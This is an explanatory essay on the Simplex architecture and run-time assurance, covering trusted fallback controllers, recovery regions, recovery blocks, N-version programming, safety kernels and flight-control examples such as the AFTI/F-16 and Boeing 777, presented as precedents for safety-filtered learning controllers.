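# The Simplex architecture and run-time assurance as precedents for safety-filtered learning

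## What problem does a trusted fallback controller solve?

The Simplex architecture is a design for computer control systems that has two controllers for the same machine. One performs well, but nobody has shown that it is safe. The other is simple and trusted, and a switch gives it control when the high-performing controller is about to make recovery impossible. Lui Sha and colleagues developed the design at Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute in the 1990s because factories and armed forces were afraid to update their software. *A Software Architecture for Dependable and Evolvable Industrial Computing Systems* (Sha, Rajkumar and Gagliardi, 1995) describes a research department that had found a way to improve a plant's yield and quality and had demonstrated it on a pilot line. The factory never installed it because the technician who wrote the control programs had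 left, and the last attempt to change the code had stopped the whole process. Simplex was meant to let new code run with a dependable controller ready to take over. Engineers have since used the same arrangement in aircraft, where they call it run-time assurance, and to guard controllers that learn.

### A car and a wall

A car driving straight at a wall is an example of a *plant*, the control engineer's word for any physical system under control. An aircraft, a pendulum or a chemical process can also be a plant. The car's *state* is the list of numbers that affect what it can do next, here its distance from the wall and its speed. A *controller* reads the state and outputs a *command*, such as an amount of acceleration or braking. The car moves a little, the state changes, and the controller reads it again. A digital flight control system repeats this loop at least ten times a second. The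 controller may be a few lines of arithmetic, a large program, a neural network or a person.

To *verify* a controller is to show that it meets its stated requirements. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2022) phrases this as the question "Did we build the system right?" and distinguishes it from validation, which asks whether it was the right system to build. For the car, one requirement might be never touching the wall. An engineer can try to show that the controller meets it by running the controller many times or by mathematical proof.

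### Why testing and proof fall short

Testing would take too long to demonstrate the reliability that life-critical systems need. Commercial aviation counts a failure as "extremely improbable" at about one in a billion flight hours. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli of NASA calculated how long it would take to demonstrate a similar standard, a one-in-a-billion chance of failure on a ten-hour mission. Such a system fails on average once in ten billion hours, so a tester with one copy would wait an average of about 1.14 million years for the first failure. With 10,000 copies running in parallel, the wait would still be 114 years, and a single failure is very weak statistical evidence.

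Fixing bugs along the way and extrapolating from the improvement doesn't help much either. Butler and Finelli tried this with data from six programs. Assuming ten inputs a second, they found that it would take 45,000 to 680,000 years, depending on the program, just for the last bug that needed fixing to appear.

Proof avoids the waiting because it can cover every input at once. It used to take too much work to be practical for large programs, but that has begun to change. In *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level*, Kaashoek and Zeldovich (2026) used AI agents to help verify xv6, a small operating system kernel of 6,657 lines. The work took 102 days, found 11 bugs, and required about 1.6 million lines of proof, roughly 240 for each line of the kernel. The resulting theorem specifies which outputs the system may produce but doesn't guarantee that it will produce any, and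 it depends on the model of the processor being correct.

Results are more mixed on *Vero* (2026), a benchmark in which AI agents must write both a program and its proof. The best configuration fully solved 27 of 43 projects. The benchmark's automatic audit can establish that a specification is satisfiable, but people still have to judge whether it describes what the program ought to do. Program size is therefore a weaker objection to proof than it was in the 1990s, but somebody must still write down exactly what correct behaviour would be before a program can be proved correct.

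Neural networks make that harder, because engineers often train a network when they cannot write the rule themselves. An annual competition tests tools that prove properties of networks. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports that the winning tool settled 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track. The competition's networks range from about 100 parameters to 138 million. The questions are mostly narrow, so this result doesn't mean that most of the job is done. A common question is whether the network's answer for a single image stays the same when every pixel changes slightly.

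One group of problems in the competition resembles the verification a controller needs. The tool must show that a safety property holds over a whole bounded range of states, and that a system that starts safe stays safe. The networks in that group have between 1,000 and 4,000 parameters, and the plants have two to six state variables. Ladner and colleagues still call neural network verification an open problem.

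Other dangers would remain even with a proof about a network's arithmetic. Nesti, Salamini and colleagues (2025), in *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety*, point out that networks usually run on general-purpose operating systems with large bodies of third-party code, which attackers can exploit, and on graphics processors whose response times vary widely. A correct braking command is useless if it arrives too late. They therefore treat the network as untrustworthy and design the rest of the system around that assumption.

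Some components cannot be verified at all. *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns* gives the example of a surgical patient who presses a button for more morphine. The infusion pump as a whole has to be safe whatever the patient does. The paper's other example is an autopilot certified at Level A, the strictest of aviation's grades for how rigorously software is developed. The autopilot takes steering commands from a flight guidance system that is too complex to certify above Level C. Designers had solved such problems case by case, and Sha wanted a general pattern.

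### Three parts, one control cycle

Sha explains the pattern with a sorting program. Suppose engineers have verified a slow sorting routine but failed to verify a fast one. They can still use the fast one if they prevent it from adding, deleting or altering items. They then check that its output is in order, which is much easier than sorting. If the check fails or the fast routine overruns its time limit, the slow routine sorts the items instead. The output is always correct and usually arrives quickly.

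A control system does not quite allow this, because often nobody can tell whether a command is *correct*. But the system can check whether the plant would still be recoverable after carrying out the command. Sha's rule is to reject any command that might lead to instability and accept every other command, even though it may not be correct.

Simplex divides this work among three parts:

- The *advanced controller* is the high-performance one that nobody has verified.
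- The *baseline controller* is the simple, trusted one that takes over.
- The *decision module* monitors the plant and chooses which of the two acts.

*Neural Simplex Architecture* (Phan, Grosu and colleagues, 2019) illustrates the idea with a ground rover whose baseline controller does nothing except brake as hard as it can. The car can use the same baseline. Suppose the car is doing 60 miles an hour, full braking stops it in 120 feet, and the control cycle lasts a tenth of a second.

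At 200 feet from the wall, the advanced controller outputs a command to hold speed. The decision module calculates that one cycle later the car would be about 191 feet from the wall at the same speed. Full braking could still stop it from there, so the module lets the command through. Some cycles later, the car is 125 feet away and the advanced controller outputs the same command. Another tenth of a second at 60 miles an hour would leave 116 feet, but the car needs 120 feet to stop. The decision module therefore discards the command and applies the baseline controller's instead, which stops the car about five feet short of the wall.

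Timing matters most in this example. At 125 feet the car was still safe, but a single command could have put it in danger. If the switch had waited until the car had too little room, the baseline controller could not have recovered. The central claim of the Simplex architecture is therefore that the plant stays safe whatever the advanced controller does, provided that the switch acts while the baseline controller can still recover.

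### Unbroken rules and safe states

A system can be unable to recover even though it has not yet broken any rule. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a car two feet from a wall and moving at 100 miles an hour. The car hasn't hit anything, but it will reach the wall in about a seventieth of a second, and even very good brakes would need some 300 feet to stop it.

The *constraint set* contains all states that break no safety rule at this moment, including the doomed car's. The *safe set* is the part of the constraint set from which a given control law (a fixed rule for turning states into commands) keeps the plant within the constraint set for all future time. The doomed car is outside every safe set because no command its brakes can carry out will save it.

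A safe set is defined for a particular controller. At 200 feet and 60 miles an hour, the car is safe under a controller that brakes hard but unsafe under one that keeps accelerating. The decision module needs the safe set of the baseline controller, which is called the *recoverable region*.

This region is *forward invariant* under the baseline controller, which means that a system that starts inside it never leaves while that controller is acting. If full braking can stop the car from where it is now, it can still stop the car after a moment of full braking. The advanced controller may take the car out of the region, which is why there is a switch.

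The guarantee follows from this. The plant starts inside the recoverable region. In each cycle, the decision module may pass the advanced controller's command only after checking that the next state also lies in the region. Otherwise it applies the baseline controller's command, and forward invariance keeps the next state in the region. Either way, the plant begins the next cycle inside the region, and the same reasoning applies again. No step depends on any fact about the advanced controller, so the guarantee holds, as Hobbs and colleagues put it, "regardless of the chosen primary controller".

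With a trusted fallback controller, engineers can make the advanced controller much more complicated, or replace it, without repeating the safety argument. This would have helped the factory in the 1995 report.

The argument still depends heavily on the rest of the system. The prediction of the next state must be right, and it comes from a model of the plant. Hobbs and colleagues warn that guarantees derived from the model are void when the real system departs significantly from it. Sha adds that engineers must verify that faults in the complex software cannot corrupt the simple component or the switching software, that the simple component runs on time, and that it works correctly under every fault the design is supposed to tolerate. Simplex still requires verification, but shifts it to parts small enough to verify.

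An advanced controller is worth keeping alongside a safe baseline controller when it performs better. The car's baseline controller can only brake, so the car needs the advanced controller to reach its destination. In other systems the difference in performance is smaller. Sha cites the Boeing 777, whose normal flight controller is new and sophisticated, and whose secondary controller uses control laws from the older 747 that have more than 25 years of service. The secondary controller can fly the aircraft well, but less efficiently. Where a simple controller meets all the requirements, Hobbs and colleagues advise using it alone, because a monitor and a switch add cost and new parts that can fail.

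### Learning by trial and error

Controllers produced by reinforcement learning are obvious candidates for a trusted fallback. In reinforcement learning, a program called the *agent* learns which actions to take by trying them. At each step it receives the state of its environment, takes an action, and gets a number called the *reward*. Over many attempts, training adjusts the agent so that the total reward rises. This requires *exploration*, which means taking actions whose results the agent cannot yet predict, and many of those actions are bad. In chess or Go, the worst outcome is a lost game, as Phan and colleagues remark. Their own agents practised for a million time steps on a simulated pendulum, and the simulation reset itself to a random starting state after every attempt. A real car that hits a wall while exploring cannot be reset this way. Designers can discourage dangerous actions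 by subtracting reward for them, but the agent may have to take such an action before it learns from the penalty, and the penalty does not guarantee that the agent will avoid the action once in service. A trusted fallback can block the action before it reaches the equipment.

### One design, many names

Researchers in several fields arrived at this arrangement separately, and they use different names for its parts. Nesti and colleagues write of a high-performance controller, a safe controller and a safety monitor. *A Container-based DoS Attack-Resilient Control Framework for Real-Time UAV Systems* (2018) uses the terms "complex controller" and "safety controller". Hobbs and colleagues, who collected these names, found at least one work that uses "baseline controller" for the *unverified* controller, the reverse of the usual Simplex meaning.

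| Part | Other names in control engineering | Counterpart in reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| Plant | System under control | Environment |
| Command | Control input | Action |
| Advanced controller | Primary, complex, high-performance, nominal or unverified controller | Agent, or its policy |
| Baseline controller | Backup, safety, high-assurance, recovery or reversionary controller; fallback | Part of a shield |
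| Decision module | Safety monitor, runtime monitor, decision logic | Part of a shield |
| Constraint set | Allowable set | Safety constraints |

Some of these names differ in meaning. A *recovery* controller handles an emergency and returns control as soon as it can, whereas a *reversionary* controller takes over the rest of the job. *Safety filter* is a broader term than Simplex. It covers any mechanism between a controller and the plant that passes safe commands and replaces or alters unsafe ones. A *shield* is a safety filter for a learning agent.

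The 1995 report also uses its own three categories for the plant's states. Mishap states involve damage or injury, operational states are the ones the application needs in order to work correctly, and hazardous states are all the others. A hazardous state can still be recoverable, unlike that of the car two feet from the wall. The report's everyday example is a child-proof medicine cap that someone has pushed down but not yet turned.

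## How did engineers guard against complex software before Simplex?

Sha explains Simplex with a sorting program that is an example of an older design, the recovery block. By the 1970s engineers knew how to keep a computer working when a part failed, by installing spares and switching to one. Spare copies of a program don't protect against its mistakes, because every copy contains the same mistakes and fails on the same input. The spare program has to differ from the original, and the system needs a way to detect when to use it.

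### Recovery blocks

Brian Randell's group at Newcastle worked on this problem. In *System Structure for Software Fault Tolerance*, Randell (1978) aimed to cope with errors that designers had left in the software as well as occasional hardware malfunctions.

A recovery block contains a primary routine, one or more alternates that do the same job differently, and an acceptance test. The computer first saves any data the routines might change, then runs the primary and applies the test to the result. If the result passes, the program moves on. If it fails, or the primary crashes, the computer restores the saved data and tries the next alternate. If no alternate passes, the block reports an error.

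A recovery block relies on its acceptance test to catch errors. Some tests are easy to write. The computer can check a square root, for example, by multiplying it by itself. But Avižienis points out that engineers need a new test for every job. If an alternate is less accurate than the primary, the test must be loose enough to accept the alternate's answers, and it will then accept equally rough answers from the primary. Tests for flight control are even harder to write. If a program outputs three degrees of elevator, the tail surface that pitches an aircraft up or down, a test that calculated the right deflection would have to be another flight control program.

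Restoring saved data, which Rushby (1993) calls backward recovery in *Critical System Properties*, also has limits. It can reset a computer's memory, but it can't return an aircraft to where it was before several bad commands reached the elevator. A controller for a moving machine therefore has to use forward recovery, which repairs the present state.

Even in memory, restoring data can go badly wrong when programs exchange messages. Suppose program A goes back to a point before it sent a message to B. B must then go back to before it received that message. If this cancels something B had sent to A, A must go back further still. Randell and Xu (2025), looking back on the Newcastle work, call this the domino effect. It can leave a group of programs with no usable recovery point. The Newcastle group's remedy was the "conversation", a scheme for coordinating recovery among interacting programs.

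### N-version programming

N-version programming replaces the acceptance test with a vote. Several teams independently write programs from the same specification, all the programs run on the same input, and the system uses the majority's output. The voter only compares outputs, so engineers don't have to write a separate test for correctness.

Suppose each of three programs fails on one input in a thousand. If their failures are independent, two or more will fail together on only about three inputs in a million. Independence is a reasonable assumption for failures caused by hardware wear, but it was much less obvious for programmers' mistakes.

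In 1986, Knight and Leveson tested the assumption in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*. Nine students at the University of Virginia and eighteen at the University of California, Irvine, each wrote a program to decide from radar reflections whether to launch an interceptor at a missile. They worked from the same specification and were told not to discuss it with each other. Each program had to pass 200 random tests before it entered the experiment. The researchers then ran all 27 programs on a million random cases and compared the results with those of another program, which had already been run on several million.

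Six of the programs never failed, and even the worst was right more than 99% of the time. But two or more programs failed on the same case 1,255 times in the million, compared with the roughly 126 times expected from their individual failure rates if failures were independent. In two cases, eight programs failed at once. Knight and Leveson rejected independence at the 99% confidence level, with a test statistic of 100.51 against a threshold of 2.33.

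The programmers had made some of the same mistakes. Four compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which is equivalent in exact arithmetic but not at a computer's limited precision. More than one forgot that three points on a straight line can form an angle of either zero or 180 degrees. Shared teaching does not seem to explain these mistakes, since programs from the two universities often failed together. Experience did not prevent them either. The most experienced real-time programmer's version shared several faults with others.

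Voting would still have reduced failures. The published counts imply that two or more programs in an average trio would have failed together on about 37 cases in a million, compared with about 700 for an average single program, a nineteenfold improvement. But if the programs had failed independently, the trio would have failed on about one case in a million, so an engineer who assumed independence would have underestimated the failure rate by a factor of more than thirty.

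The experiment covered a single problem, the programs had at most 1,004 lines, and most of the programmers had less than a year's experience outside their degrees. Knight and Leveson did not know whether the result would extend to other programs. Some supporters of N-version programming attacked the work. In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson accused these critics of making inaccurate statements about it.

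Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that no experiment can justify assuming that separate programs fail independently at the extremely low failure rates required of life-critical systems such as aircraft. As in testing a single program, the failures would take too long to appear.

Cost used to be the other objection, since N programs cost about N times as much as one. Language models have made programs much cheaper to write, and according to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026), people have started to experiment with many versions again. But the versions can still share mistakes, and they might well share more if the same model writes them all.

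### Safety kernels

Other engineers had the narrower goal of preventing particular harmful actions, an idea they borrowed from computer security. In 1972 a computer security panel recommended a *reference monitor*, a single mechanism through which every attempt to read or change data must pass. According to Rushby, it must enforce the chosen policy correctly, and nothing may bypass it or tamper with it. A *security kernel* is a small piece of trusted software that does this job on an ordinary computer, so the rest of the software need not be trusted at all for security.

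A *safety kernel* applies the same arrangement to dangerous equipment, so that every hazardous command must pass through a small trusted component. *A Safety Kernel For Traffic Light Control* (Ammann, 1994) presents a design for road junctions. Traffic lights already had a separate hardware unit that detected dangerous combinations, but it required the same minimum delay everywhere, at least 2.6 seconds between the end of one green light and the start of a conflicting one. If a traffic engineer specified four seconds of yellow and two seconds of red at a junction, the hardware unit would still accept a total of five seconds, although that junction needs six. Ammann's kernel is inside the controller, where it has the junction's own timings and can block the command before any driver sees the wrong light.

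Rushby (1989), in *Kernels for Safety*, worked out what such a component can guarantee. Let *P* be a safety rule, such as "conflicting directions never have green at the same time". Let *op\** be the set of all possible sequences of operations, including those by software outside the kernel. As Ammann presents the argument, an engineer generally has to show that

∀α ∈ *op\**: *P*(α)

or, in words, that the rule holds after every sequence α, however badly the rest of the software behaves.

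This works for faults of commission, in which a system does something it should not, but not for faults of omission, in which it fails to do something it should. A kernel affects the programs above it by withholding facilities from them, so it can make a conflicting green light impossible but cannot make the rest of the software request a green light at all. A junction whose lights stay red in every direction satisfies the rule. According to Cha (1991), in *A Safety-Critical Software Design and Verification Technique*, a kernel can enforce "negative" properties (the absence of bad actions) but not "positive" ones (the presence of good actions).

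Inaction is often safe enough. Rushby gives an example from Nancy Leveson's work on nuclear reactors, in which a protection program checks several measurements and shuts the reactor down if certain combinations are out of range. It is safer for the program to start by marking every measurement as out of range and clear each one only after checking it. If the program stalls halfway, it may then cause an unnecessary shutdown, which is expensive but not dangerous. The more obvious design marks every measurement as normal and then looks for bad ones, so a stall may cause it to miss a reason to shut down.

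An aircraft cannot safely shut down in flight, and Rushby uses flight control as the standard example of a system with no safe alternative to normal service. If a kernel blocks a bad elevator command, something still has to supply a good one.

Ammann also requires the kernel to control every variable that the safety rule mentions. The colours of the lights meet this condition because they change only when the kernel allows it, but an aircraft's height and speed also depend on the air and on what the aircraft was doing a moment ago. A kernel that enforced a rule about height would therefore need to predict the effect of each command.

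### Command-monitor pairs

In a fly-by-wire aircraft, computers pass the pilot's inputs to the control surfaces, replacing most of the direct mechanical links. Designers commonly use command-monitor pairs, in which one channel computes the command and a second checks it and can disconnect the first channel.

The Airbus A310 used a similar arrangement for its slats and flaps, the surfaces that extend from the wing for take-off and landing. As Knight and Leveson describe it, two different programs ran on separate microprocessors, and the system continuously compared their outputs. If the difference stayed above a threshold for a set time, the system disconnected. Swedish State Railways also compared two programs to control signals around Gothenburg, and turned the signals red if the programs disagreed.

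With only two channels, a disagreement doesn't show which one is wrong. This is acceptable for railway signals, which can turn red, and for the A310's flaps, because the crew had backup procedures for continuing the flight and landing without them. The main flight controls need another computer or another set of controls ready to take over. A pair also misses any mistake that both programs share, so Knight and Leveson's result mattered to aircraft designers. Cha cites it as one reason for a long public argument over the software of the Airbus A320, which had then been in service for about three years.

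The threshold is also hard to set, because it must be loose enough that harmless differences don't disconnect a healthy channel, yet tight enough to stop a faulty channel from moving the controls. An experimental American fighter showed how troublesome this could be.

### The AFTI/F-16's backup unit

The Advanced Fighter Technology Integration F-16 (AFTI/F-16) was a modified fighter that the US Air Force, NASA and the Navy used to test new flight controls. It later tested automatic ground collision avoidance. Because the aircraft was slightly unstable in pitch, its three identical digital computers had to correct its motion constantly. They also compared their outputs.

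*AFTI/F-16 Digital Flight Control System Experience* (Mackall, 1983) reports on 118 test flights over 13 months. In-flight monitoring found one real failure, a pin that had been pushed back in the wiring. It also raised 15 false alarms and three more alarms whose cause nobody found. The computers ran on separate clocks, so each read the pilot's stick at a slightly different moment. The control laws magnified the differences until they looked like failures. Engineers had already made the controls less sensitive after seeing this in ground tests, so the monitoring limited how the aircraft could fly even when nothing had broken. *Design Implications from AFTI/F-16 Flight Test* (Ishmael, Regenie and Mackall, 1984) describes an incident in which each computer reported that the other two had failed, and the pilot could not reset the system.

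Comparing three identical computers could not reveal a mistake in the software they all ran, so the designers added an independent backup, a much simpler controller built from analogue circuits. The aircraft switched to the backup if the computers could no longer identify a healthy one among themselves, or if the pilot selected it. Such a backup is called *dissimilar* because its design differs from the main system's, so it should not have the same mistakes.

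The designers wanted the backup unit to be as simple as possible. At first they planned to leave out pitch-rate feedback, the automatic correction for how fast the nose is rising or falling, even though the aircraft was unstable without some help. They later added it. No digital failure triggered the backup during the 118 flights, but pilots switched to it deliberately to test it. It was good enough to get home and land. At 1.2 times the speed of sound, however, one pilot found it so unstable from side to side that he switched back to the main system and advised against flying any faster.

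Ishmael and colleagues worried most about the moment of switching from the main system to the backup. The main system automatically limited the *angle of attack*, the angle between the wing and the oncoming air, because beyond a certain point the aircraft could go out of control and fall into a deep stall. The backup had no such limit, so if the main system failed at the maximum angle, the pilot would suddenly be without that protection and would probably lose control. A failure at high speed near the ground would also be dangerous, because the pilot would have to slow an unstable aircraft while trying not to hit anything. After the transition, a simple backup would be enough because the pilot could fly slowly and gently.

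In Simplex terms, the main system could take the aircraft outside the backup's recoverable region. One remedy is to enlarge that region. Ishmael and colleagues recommended adding angle-of-attack limits to the backup and giving it different settings for different speeds, with the main system choosing the setting in flight. But every addition makes the backup more complicated and harder to trust, and letting the main system choose the setting would make the backup depend on the software it was there to replace. The other remedy is to keep the aircraft where a simple backup can recover it, which rules out some of the manoeuvres a fighter is built for. Mackall concluded that aircraft of this kind need an analogue backup, but that a simple one cannot protect them at the extremes a digital system can reach.

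### The Boeing 777

Sha uses the Boeing 777 as an example of the second remedy. The aircraft guards against hardware failures with triple-triple redundancy, which means three flight computers with three processing channels each. Its secondary control laws come from the 747, and their long service is part of what makes them "simple" in Sha's sense. Sha judges simplicity by how much checking a component still needs, so even a complicated program can count as simple once engineers have verified it and can reuse it unchanged.

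Sha adds the condition that the 777, when flying under its normal control laws, "should fly within the stability envelope of its secondary controller". If it does, the secondary laws can take over at any moment, which was not true of the AFTI/F-16's backup. This is Sha's interpretation of the aircraft, for which he cites a 1995 paper by Y. C. Yeh on its flight controls. He states what the principle requires, but does not describe a monitor on the 777 that enforces it or say what makes the aircraft switch from one set of laws to the other.

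None of the older checks would be enough to enforce this condition. An acceptance test checks whether an output is correct, and a voter or a command-monitor pair checks whether outputs agree. On the AFTI/F-16, three healthy computers could agree on a correct command that took the aircraft to its maximum angle of attack, where the backup was least likely to save it. A wrong command can also be harmless, if the backup could easily recover from the result. To tell these cases apart, a system has to check the state that a command leads to, as Simplex does.

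## How did the original Simplex design work?

Sha and his colleagues first developed Simplex so that engineers could upgrade feedback controllers and radar systems without shutting them down, even if the new software or hardware contained mistakes. They did not design it for machine learning. In the 1995 report, they describe a factory that ran controllers from five vendors, each with its own programming interface and communication protocol. When an old machine failed, the best replacement came from yet another vendor. Nobody could predict how it would affect the timing of everything else, so the engineers had to test it extensively while the factory stood idle, and integrating it cost several times as much as buying it.

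Ready-made commercial parts added to the pressure. They kept systems affordable, but Sha, Rajkumar and Gagliardi (1996) noted in *Evolving dependable real-time systems* that vendors' upgrades, bugs included, also drove changes to the systems that used them. Gluch and Weinstock (1997), in *Workshop on the State of the Practice in Dependably Upgrading Critical Systems*, describe two upgrades that went wrong. The Ariane 5 rocket's software, based partly on Ariane 4's, could not handle the new rocket's higher velocity, and the rocket destroyed itself 39 seconds after launch. In August 1996, new software installed during scheduled maintenance took down America Online's computers for about 19 hours.

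### The upgrade paradox

Critical systems commonly ran copies of one program on several computers and acted on the majority output. The copies share any mistake in the program, and Sha and colleagues pointed out that voting also hinders improvements.

Suppose three computers control a chemical reactor by majority vote, and engineers install a better program on one of them. Whenever the new program's command differs from the old one's, the other two computers outvote it, so the upgrade has no effect. If the engineers install the new program on two computers, it wins every vote, and the voting no longer stops a bug in it from bringing down the reactor. Sha and colleagues call this the *upgrade paradox*.

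N-version programming has the same difficulty because it also votes on outputs. Replication also still has its original weakness, which is that copies share design faults. *Synergistic Simplex* (2026), which applies the Simplex idea to the perception software of autonomous systems, cites this weakness in learned components as a reason to combine different algorithms or sensors instead.

### Analytic redundancy

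A system can benefit from a better program on one of its computers only if it allows the computers' outputs to differ. Sha and colleagues based Simplex on *analytic redundancy*, in which two components may give different outputs but both meet the same stated requirements. An airliner's oxygen masks are analytically redundant to its pressurised cabin because either can keep the passengers alive. Baby formula is analytically redundant to breast milk for an infant's basic nutritional needs, though the two are not equally good. By contrast, two programs that solve the same equations by different methods should give identical answers, which Sha and colleagues call *functional redundancy*.

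Engineers write the shared requirements as a *consistency model*. It can limit a controller's inputs, its outputs and the plant's behavior, but it does not restrict how the controller works internally, so a new controller can use a completely different method from the old one. Some of the limits on the plant concern performance, such as how quickly it responds and how closely it follows its target. Others concern safety and must exclude every state that involves damage or injury, called a mishap state.

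The safety limit usually lies at the edge of the operational states, the ones the application needs, well short of a mishap. The hazardous states between the operational states and a mishap give the system room to react. A circuit breaker, for example, trips when the current leaves its normal range, before the wiring burns. Sha and colleagues define the *safety margin* as the shortest distance between an operational state and a mishap state. If the states are discrete, the margin is the smallest number of hazardous states in between, and engineers can give more weight to the ones that form stronger barriers.

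Distance alone does not show whether the plant can recover. A faster car, for example, needs more room to stop. By 1998, researchers at the Software Engineering Institute were describing the limit by whether the plant could recover. *Consistency in Dynamic Reconfiguration*, by Feiler and Li, uses the term "safety region" for the states in which a highly reliable controller can keep the plant stable.

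The consistency model can also include a comparison with an established controller. When the plant is far from its target, any reasonable controller will push it hard towards that target. A new controller that does something very different in that situation probably has a fault, although the two controllers need not agree closely in ordinary operation.

### Voting on behaviour

Simplex can run on one computer, but Sha and colleagues also designed a three-computer version that tolerates hardware failures. One computer, the *leader*, controls the plant. The other two, the *voters*, check whether the leader follows the consistency model. If a majority of the voters find that it has violated the model, the system replaces the leader with one of the voters. Sha and colleagues call this *model-based voting*.

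This avoids the upgrade paradox. Engineers can install a new program on one computer and make that computer the leader. If the new program is better, the plant benefits immediately, even though the other two computers still run the old program. The old program can take over if the new one is faulty.

Sha and colleagues state a limit on how long the replacement takes. If a violation becomes detectable at time *t*, the group replaces the leader no later than

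*t* + 2*T*<sub>max</sub>

where *T*<sub>max</sub> is the longest sampling period in the group, the time between one reading of the plant and the next. If the three computers take readings every 20, 25 and 50 milliseconds, the group replaces a bad leader within 100 milliseconds.

The computers do not need to share a clock, and synchronising them would not shorten the worst case. This is a considerable advantage over the AFTI/F-16, where small timing differences made healthy computers look faulty. The voters in Simplex check what happens to the plant, so two controllers can read a sensor at slightly different moments without either appearing faulty.

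The time limit starts when the violation becomes detectable, which may be some time after the fault occurred. The plant must also still be recoverable when the new leader takes over. If the longest sampling period is a tenth of a second, replacement could take a fifth of a second, during which a car at 60 miles an hour would travel almost 18 feet. Engineers have to allow for this distance when they set the limits in the consistency model.

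Sha and colleagues also say that the group can tolerate any number of application-level mistakes in the complex controller's software, and failures or malicious actions confined to one computer. If the group loses its leader, it continues with two computers.

### Replacing a controller while it runs

Model-based voting deals with a faulty leader, but the software on each computer also needs protection from faults in other software. Simplex divides the software into modules, each responsible for a largely independent part of the plant. Within a module, application units do the ordinary work. If the equipment cannot fail safely on its own, the module also has a *safety unit*, which holds the trusted controller. The application units may communicate only with each other and with the safety unit, which handles all communication with the rest of the system and can therefore contain a faulty application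 unit.

A fault could still reach the safety unit through the computer's memory or processor. Each module normally runs in its own area of memory, so a bug in one cannot overwrite another. A program stuck in a loop might use all the processor's time and leave none for the trusted controller. To prevent this, Sha and colleagues suggest that the operating system either compare the processor time each application unit uses with the expected amount, or give safety units higher priority so that they always run first.

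With these protections in place, engineers can replace a running component in four stages:

1. The system creates the new unit alongside the old one.
2. It gives the new unit live inputs and any stored information it needs. The new unit starts calculating, and the system monitors its output without using it.
3. The system waits until that output has settled.
4. It turns the old unit's output off and the new unit's on, after which it can delete the old unit.

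Many controllers base their commands partly on what has happened before, so a controller that started without the stored information could jolt the plant when it took over. To replace several units at the same time, the system waits until all of them have settled before switching. If any switch fails, the system can return to the old units.

The second and third stages are useful but limited tests, because the old controller is still in charge and the plant does not respond to the new one's commands. A controller that performs well in these stages may still destabilise the plant once it has control, so the monitoring has to continue after the switch.

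Sha and colleagues expected some checks to be temporary. A new component might start with built-in safety checks and detailed monitoring that slowed the system down. As the risk fell, engineers could remove some of these without changing the application program.

By 1998 a component often had three versions, which Feiler and Li call the safety, baseline and upgrade variants. The safety variant is the trusted last resort, which most later writers call the baseline controller. Feiler and Li's baseline variant is an ordinary working controller, and the upgrade variant is its proposed replacement. If the plant leaves the safety region, only the safety variant may take over. After a less serious fault, the system can return to the baseline variant and continue its task.

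### Pendulums, a diving capsule and a factory process

An inverted pendulum is a rod balanced on its end, often on a cart that moves back and forth to keep it upright. It falls within moments if the controller makes a serious mistake, so it is a good test of a fallback. For the 1995 demonstration, Sha and colleagues controlled one with a personal computer and invited audience members to rewrite the control software while it ran, inserting any bug they liked at the application level. According to the report, these changes could improve the pendulum's control but could not make it worse.

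A second demonstration used three computers and model-based voting. Visitors could now also change the hardware and system software. An improvement on one computer made the control better, but an error there could not make it worse, even if someone deliberately used full administrator privileges on that computer to cause harm.

*Architecture Reference Models for Early Safety Analysis* (Crenshaw, 2008) describes how a pendulum prototype chose between its two controllers. The software calculated a limit on the rod's angle and the cart's position, beyond which the pendulum would fall, and a second, tighter limit. The complex controller could act only within the tighter limit. Outside it, the simple controller took over while there was still room to recover. Crenshaw also notes that the early prototype could not have coped with a faulty sensor, because the software would have misjudged whether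 the pendulum was within its limits.

Feiler and Li worked with a harder version, in which two pendulums carried a rod between them. Each had its own controller, and a coordinator kept them aligned by sending both of them target positions. If one pendulum was at risk of falling, its safety variant would take over and work only to keep it upright, ignoring the targets. The other pendulum would keep following its targets, so the two would drift out of alignment. The coordinator's own safety variant would eventually detect this and try to realign them. Feiler and Li proposed identifying such conflicts in advance, so that when one pendulum began to recover, the coordinator would immediately make the other follow it. Any system with several fallbacks can have this problem, because each fallback can work correctly by itself and still interfere with the others.

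Crenshaw describes another prototype, built for the US Navy to imitate a submarine surfacing and submerging. A pump moved air in and out of a capsule, which slid up and down a metal rod in a five-foot tank of water. Four redundant control systems each had a simple and a complex controller. The simple one was robust but performed poorly, while the complex one performed better but sometimes produced faulty commands.

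*The simplex architecture for safe on-line control system upgrades* (Seto, Krogh and colleagues, 1998) applied the design to plasma-enhanced chemical vapour deposition, a standard chipmaking step that uses an electrically charged gas to lay thin films on a wafer. This application was much closer to the factories that had motivated Simplex. A manufacturing process may pose little danger to people, but stopping it is expensive, and a fallback controller can keep it running after a bad upgrade.

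### Reliability on a fixed budget

Sha gave a more general argument for the design in a 2001 article, *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity*, after moving to the University of Illinois. Foo's slides of the same title list the argument's three postulates: complex software is harder to make reliable; some bugs are much harder to find than others, so extra effort brings diminishing returns; and budgets are finite, so a team that writes several versions can put less effort into each.

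The article expresses these ideas in a formula for the probability that a program runs for a time *t* without failing:

*R* = exp(−*kCt*/*E*)

Here *C* is the program's complexity, *E* is the effort spent on it, and *k* is a constant. Doubling the complexity has the same effect as halving the effort. The formula is a simple curve that fits the postulates, so its results illustrate the argument but do not predict how real projects will turn out.

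Suppose *kCt*/*E* is 0.1 for a single program that gets the whole budget. Its reliability is exp(−0.1), or about 0.90. If three teams share the budget, each program gets a third of the effort and its reliability falls to exp(−0.3), about 0.74. A majority vote succeeds if at least two of the three programs work, which has probability

3*R*² − 2*R*³ ≈ 0.83

The three-version design is therefore less reliable than the single program, even though the calculation generously assumes that the programs fail independently.

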